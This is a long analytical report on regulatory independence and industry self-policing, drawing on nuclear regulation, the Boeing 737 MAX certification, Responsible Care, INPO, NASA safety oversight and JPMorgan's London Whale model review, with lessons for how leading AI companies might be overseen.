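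As in the American core cooling dispute, the people responsible had a warning and did not act on it. But the parliamentary commission found similar behaviour outside the ministry. In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government body that set safety guidelines, considered whether plants should prepare for a long power failure. It asked the operators to supply reasons why this was unnecessary. The parliamentary commission also concluded that the regulators lacked expertise and so depended on the companies they regulated. NISA's place inside the ministry was therefore one of several causes.

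Parliament had passed a reform law shortly before the commission reported. A new Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA in September 2012. It is attached to the environment ministry, and parliament must approve its five commissioners. The law also restricted staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power, to weaken old loyalties. Still, many of the first staff came from NISA.

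In 2024 the new authority rejected the restart of a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first such refusal under its post-Fukushima standards. It is hard to say how much the new structure contributed to the decision, because the standards were also stricter and the public had become much more hostile to nuclear power. A regulator still inside the economy ministry might also have become tougher after such a disaster.

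### When a government regulates itself

The agencies in these three cases mostly regulated private companies. A public body that runs a dangerous system itself poses a further problem, because its regulator has to punish another part of government. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared public and private facilities that did similar work under the same American environmental laws.

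There are reasons to expect public facilities to break the rules more often than private ones. A private company can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, whereas a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise the money. Punishment is also less of a threat. A fine on a public hospital takes money from the people the regulator is supposed to protect, and the Environmental Protection Agency could not realistically shut down the US Navy. Public bodies may also have powerful political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, lost in court over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption from Congress.

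For air pollution, Konisky and Teodoro studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For drinking water, they studied 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned about 89% of the utilities. Konisky and Teodoro used regressions to adjust for differences such as size, past violations, local poverty, state and year. They also adjusted for inspections in the air pollution analysis and for water source in the drinking water analysis.

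| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any air pollution violation | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority air pollution violation | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking water monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punitive measure for an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
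| A fine for an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement for a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The percentages for violations are relative to the average rate, and the absolute differences for air pollution are only about one percentage point. The largest difference in violations is in monitoring, which includes failures to take enough samples or report results on time. Konisky and Teodoro consider these violations a better sign of management's influence than health violations, which may result from a bad water source.

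The evidence on penalties is weaker because only the difference in fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the difference in formal water enforcement also counts because their data cover nearly every facility. But chance can produce small differences even in complete records, so it is safer to rely on the result for fines. When they added other kinds of industrial site to the air pollution comparison, the difference in violations was no longer significant, perhaps because the sites varied too much. Public facilities may also face harder conditions that the regressions did not account for. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

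The study does not compare separate regulators with combined ones. The Environmental Protection Agency and the state regulators were mostly separate from the plants they inspected, and public facilities still did somewhat worse. Checks by another agency may therefore be less effective when the body being checked is also part of government. A fine for a tax office that misused AI would have much the same weakness as a fine for a public hospital.

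### Why disasters are a poor sample

People usually examine a regulator's structure after something has gone badly wrong. The Cato Institute's review of Carrigan's book lists the book's three main cases as MMS, the Federal Reserve and NISA, all of which critics blamed for major failures. If 80% of regulators had another job as well, and combining jobs did no harm, three failures chosen at random would still all involve agencies with more than one job about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The real cases were not chosen at random, since an agency with an obvious conflict of interest makes a better explanation for a disaster.

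Successes attract much less attention than failures. Judged only by accidents, the AEC might count as a success, because investigators in 1979 knew of no evidence that commercial nuclear plants had ever hurt a member of the public. Failures also happen under separate regulators, as they did at Three Mile Island and in aviation after Congress removed the regulator's duty to promote flying in 1996. Comparing accidents before and after a split can also mislead. By 1979 the United States had more and larger reactors than it did under the AEC, so a serious accident had become more likely even if regulation had improved.

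Carrigan found that agencies with extra jobs tended to perform worse. Because the comparison included agencies that never had a famous disaster, it is harder to dismiss the dual-mandate theory as a product of choosing only failures.

The effects of a split are also hard to isolate, because governments usually change several things after a disaster. After Three Mile Island, the NRC put at least two resident inspectors at each plant site, set stricter requirements for training operators, and created an office to study operating records. These measures dealt directly with faults that the 1974 split had left in place, and the NRC took them without any change to its mandate.

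## What happened when companies inspected themselves?

Boeing employees did most of the government's checking of the Boeing 737 MAX. American manufacturers need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to sell a new airliner in the United States. The FAA has too few engineers to examine everything, so the law lets it authorise a company's own staff to certify that products meet the rules, a practice called delegated certification. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, congressional investigators examined thousands of Boeing's internal records, so there is unusually good evidence of what the company's checkers knew and whom they told.

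### How Boeing's employees acted for the regulator

The FAA has delegated some of its work for more than 50 years. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the current programme, which the FAA created in 2005 and had fully in place four years later. The FAA authorises a company to run a unit of employees who carry out the delegated tasks. Boeing called these employees authorised representatives. They worked for Boeing but had a duty to represent the FAA's interests.

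Boeing had to show that each part of a design met the rules. For delegated tasks, an authorised representative then judged whether the part complied. The FAA reviewed the representatives' work, focusing on the riskier items, and issued a certificate for the whole design.

The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or safety-critical for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX, or 32%, to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks, or 87%. Delegation on this scale was common. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

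The 2005 programme also gave the FAA less say over who did the work. A former Boeing safety engineer who had served under both programmes told *The Seattle Times* that under the old one, engineers knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. The FAA could still remove a representative for poor work, but it rarely did, and one earlier case took more than three years.

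### What the FAA did not hear

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the pilots lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019.

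Boeing's representatives had known about several of the dangers for years. In 2012, a company test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

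In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. They warned in their minutes that calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to the plan. In 2020 a Boeing lawyer replied that the team had only agreed to keep using the name MCAS, but the committee pointed out that, according to the same record, the name was for internal use only.

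In 2015 a representative asked whether a single failed sensor could trigger MCAS wrongly. The next year a representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, because a test pilot had struggled with this during a flight. Boeing made small adjustments after the second question but concluded there was "No real requirement violation". Nobody passed either concern to the FAA.

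These two warnings support the main argument for self-policing, that insiders find more. Boeing's own people identified both faults central to the crashes more than two years before the first crash. But their colleagues explained the problems away, and the warnings went no further.

Most of this silence broke no rules. The representatives had no specific duty to report the simulator result or their own concerns. After the first crash, FAA staff concluded in a draft review of MCAS that Boeing had complied with the regulations, including in what it told the FAA. Braithwaite's proposal, enforced self-regulation, would have required the head of compliance to tell the government whenever management overruled a checker.

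One clearer breach involved a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. By 2017 Boeing knew that the alert did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft. The FAA's acting head later confirmed that the approved design required a working alert. A representative knew about the fault and did not report it, and Boeing continued to deliver the aircraft.

Even when information reached the FAA, it did not always reach the right office. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA officials responsible for pilot training to let it remove MCAS from the flight manual. The officials agreed, and did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. FAA test pilots in another office knew about it from taking part in the tests but did not tell their colleagues. The committee could not establish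 whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

### Pressure on the checkers

Boeing surveyed the members of its certification unit in November 2016, when work on the 737 MAX was at its height, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. More than 520 people took part, and 39% of respondents had felt "undue pressure". Of that group, 80% had felt it more than once. In addition, 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The causes of pressure they named included heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion from having two roles.

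When members of Congress asked Boeing's chief executive about the survey, he emphasised that 97% of respondents understood how to report such pressure. That figure is compatible with the others because employees can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to do so. The survey measured what people felt, not how many certification decisions changed because of the pressure.

Boeing's managers had strong reasons to hurry. The company was competing with a new Airbus model, and senior staff kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Boeing gave the chief engineer of the 737 MAX restricted stock options after the first flight, as thanks for keeping to the schedule. It also cut 2,000 hours of planned electronics testing in 2012 to save money. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model.

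The FAA was a weak check on Boeing. Its managers sometimes overruled its technical experts and sided with the company, as they did over the 737 MAX's rudder cables. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to turning up at a knife fight "with Nerf weapons". In a draft survey from February 2020, 56% of respondents in the agency's aircraft certification service thought external pressure interfered with safety decisions.

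The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. American airlines also had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers were doing much of their own certification. The committee acknowledges this record but thinks it made Boeing and the FAA complacent. Delegation seems to have worked well enough for familiar designs and failed on a new system, the kind of work the FAA had meant to keep for itself.

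### Delegation since the crashes

Aviación al Día's *FAA Extends Program Allowing Boeing to Perform Certain Tasks* (2025) recounts that Congress passed broad reforms of aircraft certification in December 2020. The new law, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. It also gives the FAA approval over individual members of a company's certification unit and forbids supervisors to interfere with their work. Congress still let the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, but tried to stop them from withholding safety information and pressuring certification staff, two problems that the 737 MAX had exposed.

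The FAA separately withdrew Boeing's delegated power to issue airworthiness certificates, which every finished aircraft needs to confirm that it is safe to operate. Boeing lost this power for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In August 2023, FAA oversight officials asked their superiors to let Boeing issue certificates again, according to a Senate Commerce Committee document. Five months later, a panel failed in flight on an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 that was missing four key bolts. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, admitted that its oversight had been "too lenient".

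In May 2025 the FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years. According to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025), the criteria included whether Boeing had banned interference with members of the unit, and whether the unit could audit itself, act on the results and complete projects independently. The FAA saw improvements "in most areas", which implies that some had not improved.

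The FAA (2025) announced that, from September 2025, its inspectors and Boeing's unit would take alternate weeks issuing airworthiness certificates for some aircraft. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) reported that eight months of data showed comparable production quality whichever side issued the certificates. On 20 July 2026, it let Boeing resume issuing them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

Regulators rarely compare self-inspection with their own inspection so directly, and the result is good evidence that Boeing's unit can do this job under close supervision. It is weaker evidence of how the unit will perform when supervision relaxes, because Boeing knew the FAA was watching and had much to gain from a good result. The comparison also covered finished aircraft, whereas MCAS was a design fault. Meanwhile, the trade association NBAA (2025) reports that the FAA has extended delegation through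 a revised order that lets authorised companies do some certification of pilots and other aviation staff.

### Responsible Care

A regulator reviewed the work of Boeing's checkers, but the American chemical industry tried policing itself without such a review. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

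The programme had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but it set no limit on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but could decide by how much. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the trade association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody from outside had to verify the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time the first large study appeared.

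In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) examined whether peer pressure, shared values and the exchange of good ideas could improve member companies' behaviour without formal penalties. Some companies might instead join for the good name and do little else. Membership could even hide careless companies by making them look like careful ones.

King and Lenox used records for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996. American law required plants to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of the most toxic, such as arsenic, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

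Large plants pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant with s employees, separately for each branch of the industry and each year:

E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

They subtracted this figure from the plant's actual emissions. A positive result meant the plant was dirtier than others of its size making similar products. They then averaged the results across each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight.

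Companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and they were dirtier than comparable non-members. After 1990 they improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions while falling behind non-members.

The finding that members did worse is uncertain. The effect was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The safer conclusion is that there was no sign that Responsible Care made its members cleaner any faster.

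A later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, supports the more pessimistic reading. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. For comparison, pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year.

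The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A different statistical method also gave a benefit, but one less than a quarter as large.

One possible explanation is that an explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its own workers, while most of the damage from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. That would give companies a selfish reason to follow good advice about accidents and ignore similar advice about pollution. Neither study tested this, but it fits the theory that institutions accept more risk when outsiders suffer most of the damage.

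From 2005 the trade association required members to have outside certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents. If membership had already prevented many accidents, outside inspection may have had little left to improve. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that outside inspection is enough.

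### The nuclear operators' inspectorate

The best-known success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The political scientist Joseph Rees described it in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the companies' belief that a serious accident at one plant could ruin them all.

INPO inspects its members' plants with teams that include experienced staff from other nuclear companies. It scores each plant and reads the scores out at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives. An executive whose plant does badly is embarrassed in front of the people whose opinion matters most to them, and who have good reason to be angry. A poor score can also make a plant's insurance more expensive.

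Besides embarrassment, plants faced possible closure by the NRC, the public regulator. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator the "gorilla in the closet". INPO could settle most problems privately because everyone knew the NRC might step in if it failed.

Rees judged that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents, but he had no similar companies outside INPO to compare with its members. The NRC also tightened its own oversight after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The evidence that INPO succeeded is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution.

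### When companies keep their promises

Fear for a shared reputation cannot explain why INPO did better. Chemical companies had the same fear, since most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. A trade association can protect that reputation by changing public opinion without changing what its members do. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) adds that a failure often hurts the whole industry, so each company is tempted to leave the hard work to the others.

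In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial sites that were covered by the Clean Air Act and had committed to police themselves. They looked across many industries to see which sites went on to improve. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

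These findings support part of the case for backing self-regulation with the threat of government action. Close surveillance helps, but promises that companies make under threat from a regulator may be less reliable than those they make freely. Self-policing also seems to work worst for the companies that most need to improve. King similarly concludes, in the Tuck School of Business paper *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes depend on outside pressure and impartial checks of whether members comply. He adds that members need a forum to revise the rules as circumstances change.

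The table compares the three cases with the leading AI companies.

| Condition | Boeing and the 737 MAX | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | Leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies involved | Yes | No, 130 to 160 members | Yes | Yes |
| Weak competition between them | No | No | Yes, because of government regulation | No |
| Inspection by people from outside the company | Partly, and less as the project went on | Not required | Yes | Partly, and mostly by invitation |
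| Bad findings reach a regulator that can punish | Often not | Not through the programme | Yes, in serious cases | Partly, through reports to the EU's AI Office |

Three cases cannot show which condition matters most, because INPO differed from the others in several ways at once. Short and Toffel's larger study gives some reason to emphasise the regulator. Competition is probably the hardest difference for AI companies to overcome. A nuclear company lost little by letting another company's engineers inspect its plant, but an AI company that let a competitor inspect its work could reveal how it trains its models. AI companies would therefore find it difficult to copy INPO's peer inspections, even though they are few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room.

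Reporting would be easier to copy. The EU's *Code of Practice* already requires companies that sign it to report serious incidents and to justify the risks of each model. But Boeing's representatives knew about the dangers of MCAS before there was any incident to report. Under a rule that covered only accidents, the FAA would not have received their warnings until after the first crash.

Outsiders also need a way to tell whether self-policing works. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law made every sizeable plant publish its emissions of each chemical, whether or not its owner had joined. AI companies choose many of their own safety tests and change them from one model to the next. Nobody could repeat the study for AI safety promises without results that are comparable across companies and over time.

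## What makes an internal checking unit effective?

Boeing's certification staff noticed the faults in MCAS but could not get anyone to act on them. NASA, other American agencies and large banks have spent decades trying to build internal checking units that do better.

### Prosecutors and judges in one agency

Many American agencies investigate, prosecute and judge companies. At the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, the commissioners vote to bring a complaint, staff lawyers argue it before one of the agency's own judges, and the commissioners make the final decision. In *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (OpenJurist), a federal appeals court explains that Congress required an internal separation to reduce the unfairness of combining these jobs.

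Under section 554(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide that case or a factually related one, or advise the people who do. The employee may still appear openly as a witness or as the agency's lawyer. The judge may not work under anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency, and may not discuss disputed facts with anyone unless all parties have notice and a chance to take part.

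*Separation of Functions* (1984) describes the purpose of the separation as protecting the independence and objectivity of the judging. Someone who has spent two years building a case usually wants to win it, and can give one-sided advice without being dishonest. Under section 554(d), having worked on the prosecution is enough to disqualify an adviser, without proof of bias. A court can check compliance by asking who spoke to whom. Agencies also copy the rule into their own procedures. The housing department's version, in eCFR's *Separation of functions*, covers both staff who prosecuted the dispute and staff who tried to settle it.

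The Act's separation rule has three exceptions: applications for a first licence, disputes over the rates and practices of utilities and carriers, and the heads of the agency. The first two exist largely because Congress thought such decisions resembled policy-making, in which officials need help from the technical staff who studied the application. This reasoning matches Carrigan's argument about coordination. But the first exception means that the Act does not require separation when an agency approves a new product, which is the closest thing in administrative law to launching an AI model.

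The third exception lets the same commissioners vote to prosecute a company and later judge it. Congress thus separated the two jobs among staff but left them together at the top, much as it did at the Atomic Energy Commission. In a 1975 case about Wisconsin's medical licensing board, the Supreme Court ruled that combining investigation and judgement does not by itself make a hearing unfair.

Even among the staff, it can be unclear when the separation begins. In a 1997 dispute at the CFTC, which regulates commodity futures, Judge Levine ruled that section 554(d) applied to the enforcement division as soon as the commissioners voted to bring charges. He ordered the division to show him its written communications with the commissioners and to list the staff who had spoken to them. Prosecutors have to talk to commissioners before such a vote so that the commissioners can decide whether to bring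 the case, which means the commissioners have already heard one side when the separation starts.

The section also covers only hearings that a law requires an agency to decide on a formal record. It does not cover most inspections, purchases and informal approvals, or an agency's decision that its own software is safe to use. An agency can remove one of the judges only for good cause, which a separate board must confirm. In February 2025 the Justice Department said it considered this protection unconstitutional.

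### NASA's safety staff before Columbia

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found a "silent safety" programme that lacked staff, independence and authority. It recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency.

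NASA set up the safety office within months, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), its head never got that direct authority. Safety staff at the space centres still received most of their money from the programmes they were checking. GAO pointed this out in 1990 and reported that most of NASA's safety managers thought central funding would make them independent. NASA did not change the funding, and in 1999 another review team found that the safety organisation was still not independent enough.

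In February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia's wing failed on re-entry, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged the wing during launch. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers refused. The engineers then had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The safety staff who attended the meetings were largely silent.

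The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced much of this silence to how NASA organised and paid for safety. Programmes "bought" safety work from the centres, so a programme's budget determined how much checking it got. The shuttle programme's manager had a safety staff of one. One official in Houston held four roles across the space centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters, so he was supposed to assess his own activities independently. The safety staff also couldn't do their own detailed analyses, so they could either approve the engineers' work without much scrutiny or argue against people who had more information.

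### Organisations that did better

The board compared NASA with two US Navy programmes and a non-profit corporation that checks rockets for the Air Force. Naval Reactors is the most interesting of these for self-policing. It designs, builds and maintains the nuclear reactors on Navy ships and also sets the limits within which crews may run them. It had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident.

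At Naval Reactors, the engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety, rather than a separate office, while other people manage budgets and schedules. The director serves for at least eight years, long enough to outlast most projects and many superiors. Leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, management has to look for the weaknesses itself. The program's record is strong evidence that one institution can build a dangerous technology and police it well. However, the Navy chose its reactor designs for long service and trained every operator itself, which makes the work steadier than developing something new each year.

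The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit, follows each Air Force rocket from design to launch and then tells the Air Force by letter whether it is ready. It has its own laboratories and no schedule or budget to protect. The board reported a failure probability of 2.9% for launches with this checking, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches, and credited the corporation with a significant reduction in engineering errors. The checking probably does not explain the whole difference, because the two groups may also have differed in the age of their rockets and in how much their customers spent on quality.

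### The independent technical authority

The board wanted NASA to create an independent technical authority. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The authority's engineers would set the technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and check that a shuttle was ready to launch. Only they could grant a waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting a standard. Headquarters would pay for the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, so a manager who wanted to fly with a part outside its limits would have to ask people who gained nothing from an on-time launch.

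The board also asked for the headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. In 2002, a task force had gone further, suggesting that NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety unit each hold one of three "keys" to a launch, so that the safety unit could stop any flight. The board thought this imperfect but agreed that an independent unit should be able to halt preparations.

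NASA opened an engineering and safety centre in 2003 that could run its own tests, and gave its chief engineer technical authority in 2005. It later divided this authority among engineering, safety and medical officials, who can appeal past the programme manager, ultimately to the administrator, when they disagree. According to BTW Media, an independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the board's 15 conditions for flying again. Discovery also shed a large piece of foam when it flew in July 2005.

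The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against the next launch because foam on one part of the fuel tank could still break off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight is little evidence that Griffin was right. Under the new arrangement the checkers had no veto, but their objections reached the person making the decision, as the engineers' worries in 2003 had not.

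### Starliner

The best recent test of NASA's system is Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the space station. Its thrusters malfunctioned on the first crewed flight in June 2024. NASA sent the capsule home empty, and the two astronauts came back on a SpaceX craft in March 2025.

In February 2026, NASA released the results of an independent investigation into the Starliner incident. The investigators blamed a combination of hardware failures, gaps in testing, leadership mistakes and cultural breakdowns. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, they found that NASA's hands-off management of Boeing had left it without the knowledge to certify the capsule confidently. They also found that NASA's wish to keep two companies able to carry crews had influenced how it judged the risks.

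NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote that advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds" (The Space Review). He told reporters that the most troubling failure was in leadership and decision-making, at NASA as well as at Boeing (Michigan Public, 2026). NASA's technical authority was supposed to prevent these problems and had existed for almost twenty years. But NASA was now buying a service instead of running its own vehicle, so its engineers could be independent of the programme and still know too little about Boeing's design to challenge it. The decision to bring the capsule back empty counts in NASA's favour, since it was expensive and embarrassing for the programme.

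NASA acknowledges that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges in its 2025 annual report. The panel also praised NASA for improving its risk management. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the panel thinks such an authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, the same standards in every programme, enough resources, and lasting support from leaders. The panel was concerned that departing staff, changes of leadership and uncertain budgets would weaken it.

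### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use mathematical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they could lose. A wrong model can make a dangerous position look safe. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addressed this problem in joint guidance known by its Fed reference number, SR 11-7.

Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them corrected. The regulators said this depended on three things.

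- Incentives are better when the challengers are separate from the developers and when their pay and the bank's culture reward criticism.
- Competence means enough technical skill to understand the model and find its faults.
- Influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers.

The regulators did not treat independence as an end in itself, and they let developers do some of the testing as long as an independent person reviewed it critically. They wanted reviewers to have no stake in whether the model passed, and they wanted reviewers' independence judged by what the reviewers did as well as by whom they reported to.

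### The London Whale

Nine months later JPMorgan, the largest American bank, gave its reviewers a model that its traders badly wanted. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It held a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The positions became so big that other traders called the man behind them the "London Whale".

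The office measured its risk partly by "value at risk", here the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit and pushed the bank over the bank-wide limit of $125 million. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. Meanwhile the office was finishing a new model, because its staff thought the old one overstated the risk.

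The bank's Model Review Group approved the new model at the end of January. In March 2013, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the office's value at risk had immediately fallen from $132 million to $66 million. The drop brought the office within its limit, although the office had not made its positions any safer.

Part of the improvement may have come from an arithmetic mistake. The model's author meant to divide each change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

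intended: (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

actual: (new − old) / (new + old)

If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended formula gives 9.5% and the actual one gives 4.8%. The error always halves the result, so markets look half as volatile as they are. JPMorgan could not establish in its own inquiry when the error entered the spreadsheet, so the error may not explain the whole drop.

The reviewers had seen warning signs. Staff had to copy figures between spreadsheets by hand, and the reviewers approved the model on the understanding that the investment office would automate the process, which it never did. The bank's inquiry found some evidence that pressure from the investment office made the reviewers hurry, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook the flaws.

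With the lower figure, the office could take more risk. The Senate investigators found that the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. In February a different risk measure projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and a senior risk manager in the investment office dismissed the result as "garbage". The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion. The projection was close partly by luck, since the traders kept adding to their positions, but the bank had ignored a serious warning. Between January and April the office broke its risk limits more than 330 times.

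A second checking unit, which verified the traders' prices, also failed. It accepted values so generous that the bank later had to lower its first-quarter results by $660 million before tax. The outside regulator, the OCC, did not ask why when JPMorgan told it in January that the new model would greatly reduce the reported risk.

Rejecting the model might not have prevented the loss. Dimon had already raised one limit and could have raised it again, and the losses came from bad trades rather than bad measurement. But a rejection would have left the office visibly over its limit, and senior managers would have had to keep openly allowing the breach.

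### What replaced the 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists older guidance on credit scoring and money-laundering models that they withdrew at the same time. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the phrase "effective challenge". Challengers now need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes.

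The new text puts less weight on structure. The regulators write that the quality of a review depends on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure", although they still mention conflicts of interest between developers and reviewers. JPMorgan's case partly supports them, since a separate group reviewed the model badly. But a bank examiner can verify a reporting line in an afternoon, and may need weeks to find out whether a review was rigorous. If examiners pay less attention to structure, they will have to spend more time assessing rigour.

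The regulators also accept that a bank with an "urgent business need" may use a model before the review is complete, with extra limits or monitoring. JPMorgan's investment office could have claimed such a need in January 2012. Regulators will not criticize banks merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law.

The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or AI agents, which carry out tasks. The Federal Reserve calls them "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to ask for public comments on AI models, including generative AI and agents. For now, federal guidance on internal challenge is more detailed for a bank's older statistical models than for its newest AI.

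### Comparing the checkers

The table applies the six features of independence to agency judges, the shuttle's safety staff at the time of the Columbia accident, and JPMorgan's model reviewers.

| Feature | Agency judges | Shuttle safety staff, 2003 | JPMorgan's reviewers, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The agency | NASA | The bank |
| Who can remove them | The agency, for good cause that a separate board confirms | NASA | The bank |
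| Who pays them | The agency | Largely the programme they checked | The bank |
| What they can see | The evidence both sides present | What the programme shared, with little analysis of their own | The model and limited tests of it |
| What they can stop | A case, unless the agency's heads reverse them | Very little in practice | Use of the model |
| What they can publish | Written decisions, usually public | Internal reports | Internal reports |

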